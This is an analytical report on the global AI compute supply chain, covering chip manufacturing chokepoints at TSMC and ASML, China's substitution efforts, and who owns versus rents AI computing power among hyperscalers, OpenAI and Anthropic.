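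This margin is narrowing. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that advanced processes for AI chips were in short supply in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts a worse shortage over the next few years, as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometre process.

The memory shortage also shows in chip designers' spending. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of their spending on components in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. The estimates for the two periods overlap if every component's price is at the unfavourable end of its range, but not if only the price of memory is uncertain. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Much of this reflects designers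 buying more memory, since Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and its H100 carried 80. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Because memory production uses these machines, a shortage at ASML could hold back memory as well as processors.

Rival chip designs do little to diversify manufacturing. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium reduce dependence on Nvidia's designs and software, but they compete with Nvidia's chips for the same wafers, packaging and memory. A fault in TSMC's packaging plants would delay all of these chips at once. Nvidia has done best in this competition. Its use of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nearly tripled in 2025, while the market doubled.

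### Can money replace these suppliers? The case of China

China has a stronger reason than any other country to replace TSMC and ASML, and a lot of money to spend on it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine there. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. Chinese companies stocked up before the memory rules took effect. Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, that month alone.

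Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them on older lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 amounts to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4.5 per cent of Nvidia's, so it does not appear to be catching up.

Huawei looks much stronger in its home market. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 34 per cent of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent. The figures come from a report by the research firm IDC, which Reuters obtained and TechNode cited in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 per cent in a year, while Huawei's had risen from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came third with 7 per cent. IDC's figures for all of 2025 were 55 per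 cent for Nvidia and 41 per cent for Chinese makers combined, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

These shares count chips without adjusting for how powerful they are. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had included, or whether they covered advanced chips such as the B300. Total shipments also seem to have been flat. Nvidia's 34 per cent share implies a total of about 2 million chips in the half-year, the same rate as the 4 million in 2025. On this count, Chinese makers have replaced Nvidia's lost shipments without increasing the country's supply of chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the Chinese makers' share above half by July, with Nvidia still ahead in training the most capable models.

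Decisions by the American and Chinese governments also contributed to Nvidia's decline in China. American export controls first stalled sales of its H200 chip. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. Chinese companies also need approval to import the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). Huawei's share of the Chinese market is therefore partly a result of both governments' policies, which have shielded it from competition.

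Chinese factories still depend on ASML. China took 33 per cent of the machines ASML sold in 2025, down from 41 per cent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. That is roughly a hundred lithography machines, all of older types. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even once a prototype works, a machine that can run around the clock in a factory would still be years away.

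China's experience supports calling ASML a chokepoint, since years of heavy spending have not produced a substitute. It is weaker evidence of how much any one supplier matters, because the controls cut off EUV machines, other factory equipment, memory and TSMC's services at the same time. We therefore can't tell from Huawei's low output which of these holds it back most, or whether a company that is free to buy from ASML could replace TSMC by spending enough. Samsung and Intel are a better test of that second question.

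### Is the dependence easing?

Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines, long experience and government support, but so far neither has taken much business from TSMC. Samsung's foundry revenue fell 3.9 per cent in 2025, while TSMC's rose 36 per cent. According to Counterpoint Research, Samsung's main task is still to raise the yield (the proportion of chips that work) of its 2-nanometre process. But demand for its 4- and 5-nanometre processes has been growing, and a long shortage at TSMC could bring it more customers.

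Intel has made more technical progress. It now mass-produces some of its PC processors in Oregon with ASML's newest type of EUV machine and gets the same yields as with the standard type, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But these are Intel's own chips, and they are much smaller than AI processors. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so good yields on PC processors do not guarantee good yields on AI chips.

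Packaging may be easier to diversify. TSMC's CoWoS still leads, but TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* names two emerging alternatives. One is EMIB-T, a version of Intel's method of joining chips with small silicon bridges, which avoids the cost of a large interposer. The other is fan-out panel-level packaging, which uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Either could give designers a second source for packaging, though most would still need TSMC to make the processor. TSMC's expansion of CoWoS relieves the shortage but doesn't give customers another supplier. Samsung and Intel also need ASML's machines as much as TSMC does.

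Dependence on TSMC also differs from dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its advanced factories and nearly all of its CoWoS plants. As a dominant supplier, TSMC can raise prices or decide which customers to serve first. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake could stop production in Taiwan no matter who owned the factories. TSMC's plants abroad offer some protection against these events, but not against its market power.

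TSMC began volume production in Arizona on a 4-nanometre process in late 2024, and Nvidia presented the plant's first wafer of Blackwell processors in October 2025. The processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging at that time, so the plant could not have kept Nvidia supplied through a blockade of Taiwan. TSMC also plans packaging plants in Arizona, and has said that the state will eventually hold about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below. Most of the rest would stay in Taiwan. Ordering from Samsung in South Korea or Intel in Oregon would reduce dependence on both TSMC and Taiwan, but the two companies currently make few of the leading AI chips.

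If production in Taiwan stopped, ASML and the Korean memory makers could keep operating, but they would have few AI chip factories left to supply. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a stoppage would first cut off growth in computing power. Companies that already owned large numbers of chips would have an advantage that newcomers could not overcome by spending more.

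## Who owns AI computing power, and who has to rent it?

Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its largest users, own almost none. A company can therefore rank very differently by cloud revenue, by the AI chips it owns and by the chips it uses for its own models.

### The general cloud market

Most published cloud market shares cover rented storage, databases and ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon took 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) put the shares a year earlier at 29, 20 and 13 per cent. The three companies' combined share has stayed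 between 61 and 63 per cent since 2023, while Google has gained on Amazon. Adding up the squares of all the shares that Synergy lists gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,360, below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

This ranking is a poor guide to who owns AI chips. Meta, one of the largest owners, is missing because it has no cloud division. Anthropic appears with 2 per cent, although it rents nearly all the computers that run its services.

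### Who owns the chips

No hyperscaler publishes a full count of its AI chips, so Epoch AI starts from its estimates of total sales and divides them among the buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. The company has regularly reported that large cloud companies or hyperscalers account for around half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not give a figure for each.

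Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split that half. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centres brought in about 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was a little over 21 per cent. Epoch AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share of data-centre sales from 11 per cent to about 13 per cent in 2025, because a constant share would have meant that a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia while Meta was expanding its AI work.

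Using this method, Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and its own TPUs made up almost four-fifths of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The table compares these holdings with the computing power that the leading developers used for research, training and inference, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

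| December 2025, millions of H100-equivalents | Owned | Used for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | about 5 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | about 2.3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| Oracle | just over 1 | no estimate |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | about 0.6 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
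| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |

The concentration index for owners is about 1,250, roughly a quarter of that for chip designers, because Nvidia's share of design is far larger than any one company's share of the installed chips. Ownership was becoming more concentrated until the end of 2025. The trend since then is unclear because Nvidia has sold a growing part of its output to smaller clouds, while Google has sharply increased its production of TPUs.

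Epoch AI assigns each chip to the company that controls it, without applying strict legal tests. Outside investors partly own some of the computing power it counts as a technology company's own, including at some of xAI's data centres. These arrangements spread financial risk more widely than the table suggests, but they may not spread control.

Smuggled chips are a larger gap in Epoch AI's ownership data. The data give Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta each holds, but exclude chips that entered China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a separate estimate that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle figure of 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to between 8 and 9 per cent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman,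 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the efficiency of a typical Nvidia fleet in late 2025, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Taiwanese factories package almost all advanced AI chips, so Taiwan's export records can be used to track where the chips go, regardless of who owns them. From such customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models. A chip's location doesn't always show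 who controls it, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China.

The largest owners are still adding computing power quickly. For 2026, Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Not all of this goes on AI, and Amazon in particular spends a large part of its budget on warehouses and other retail facilities. Still, OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for the year is less than a quarter of Amazon's planned investment, and most of it goes on renting chips that OpenAI will not own when the contracts end. Epoch AI projects that hyperscalers' capital spending will pass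 $1 trillion in 2027.

### Who uses the chips

The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest of the five in one respect, because the company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's fleet resembles the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. A second method divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices and gives 1.64 million.

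The estimate for Anthropic rests largely on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. That is nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, but OpenAI may also have overstated the figure. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses.

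The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million of those were running if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. On that assumption, the five developers used about 38 per cent of the computing power in operation. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51 per cent. The rest probably served smaller language-model developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

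Only Google and Meta are among both the five largest owners and the five largest users of AI computing power. Meta also uses its chips to select what people see on Instagram and Facebook. Google allocates about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that buy access to Gemini. Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of their capacity. They also have their own AI laboratories, but Epoch AI judges these much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Renting allowed OpenAI to triple its power capacity in each of two years without first raising the money to build it.

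### How ownership could become power

Owners have the most influence when chips are scarce, because they decide who gets the next ones. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said demand for AI on the company's cloud would exceed capacity through 2027, according to a headline in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). Google has to divide its TPUs between DeepMind and competitors such as Anthropic.

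A signed contract limits a cloud company's freedom to reassign its chips. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on multi-year contracts, so its providers can't simply take the chips back when another customer offers more. But a developer that quadruples its computing power in a year, as OpenAI did in 2025, gets three-quarters of its year-end capacity from new agreements, so it depends more on how cloud companies allocate new capacity than on its existing contracts.

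Cloud companies also own parts of the developers they supply. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, part of it in later instalments. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google held 14 per cent of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat.

US Federal Trade Commission staff examined these three partnerships in a January 2025 report, using documents the agency had ordered the companies to hand over. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in return for equity, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to be a preferred or exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers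 to get chips and engineers, and costlier for the partners to change supplier. Cloud companies could also learn commercial secrets from developers they compete with. The staff thought these risks worth watching, but the report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI's policy but had not gained control, so there was no merger to review.

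Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has since loosened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud supplier and later had the first right to provide any new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, although OpenAI committed at the same time to buying $250 billion of its cloud services. The two companies renegotiated again in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives its 20 per cent share of what Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's models on its own cloud, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic still shares revenue with the cloud companies that sell its models, and paid them $360 million in 2025, about 8 per cent of its revenue. That sum is modest, but a developer may not control the chips that a cloud company uses to serve its models, in which case it can't switch them to research.

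The other concern is that switching cloud providers can be difficult and expensive. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed an investigation of the British cloud market, where Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of spending on infrastructure. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year, which the CMA attributed partly to fees for moving data out of a cloud and to technical differences between clouds. It also objected to Microsoft's licensing terms, which made Microsoft software more expensive to run on rival clouds. The inquiry group recommended that early in 2026 the CMA prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules of conduct on them.

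That evidence applies better to ordinary businesses, which have years of data and software in one cloud, than to frontier developers. For a frontier developer, the choice of chip may be a bigger obstacle to switching clouds than its data. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic can rent these chips only from Amazon, so it would have to adapt its software to different chips to move that work to another cloud. But Anthropic appears to use more than half of all Trainium2 chips, so Amazon would struggle to replace it as a customer.

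### The case for renting

OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the three largest users of frontier computing power while owning almost none. A developer that rents a gigawatt avoids an up-front cost of about $38 billion and starts work in buildings that already have power and cooling. It can also leave much of the risk of ageing chips to the owner, though a long contract shifts some of it back to the developer. These cases suggest that a developer does not need to own chips to reach the frontier. They are weaker evidence for smaller developers, since both companies had large investments from their cloud providers.

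OpenAI and Anthropic have also added suppliers. OpenAI, which already rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, signed with Google and Amazon in 2025 and expanded the Amazon agreement in February 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google until it added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. A customer with five suppliers can rent additional computing power from whichever offers the best terms, even if it can't easily move its existing work.

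CoreWeave is one of the neoclouds, younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It went from almost no cloud revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter within two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026 it had 2 per cent of the cloud market, a share worth over $3 billion, and SpaceX had 3 per cent. Even the hyperscalers rent from such companies. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, as Fitzgerald noted. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would find it very hard to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

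Anthropic has reduced its dependence on two competitors by renting computing power from a third, SpaceX, which also develops its own models. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud bill for 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium.

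### Would developers' own chips disperse control?

OpenAI and Anthropic now want to own some of their computing power. Anthropic has a $50 billion infrastructure plan and intended to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, while OpenAI has its own chip. At first, this adds two owners to a market dominated by five. But ownership could become more concentrated if the two companies keep growing faster than everyone else.

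In May 2026, Epoch AI illustrated how quickly that could happen. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third annually:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share reaches 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent in just under five. The starting point is reasonable because the December 2025 estimates put the two companies at about 18 per cent of the computing power in operation.

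If the two companies came to own all the computing power they use in the scenario, ownership would become less concentrated for the first few years of their growth and more concentrated after that. Assuming they split their share equally and the other owners' shares stay in their present proportions to one another, the concentration index would fall from about 1,250 to 1,000 when the two companies together owned 20 per cent. It would return to about 1,250 at 40 per cent and exceed 3,200 at 80 per cent.

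Epoch AI meant these growth rates as an illustration and doubted that they could last. As the two companies take up more of the world's supply, they can't keep growing faster than that supply. To sustain fourfold growth from that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought this feasible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. OpenAI's internal forecast of somewhat over 10 gigawatts in 2027 implies slower growth in power than the company achieved in 2024 and 2025.

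If OpenAI and Anthropic kept renting, the hyperscalers would own the chips but depend on two customers for most of their AI business, and each side would find the other very hard to replace. If OpenAI and Anthropic bought the chips, they would hold both most of the world's AI computing power and some of its most capable models, a combination that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle do not have today.
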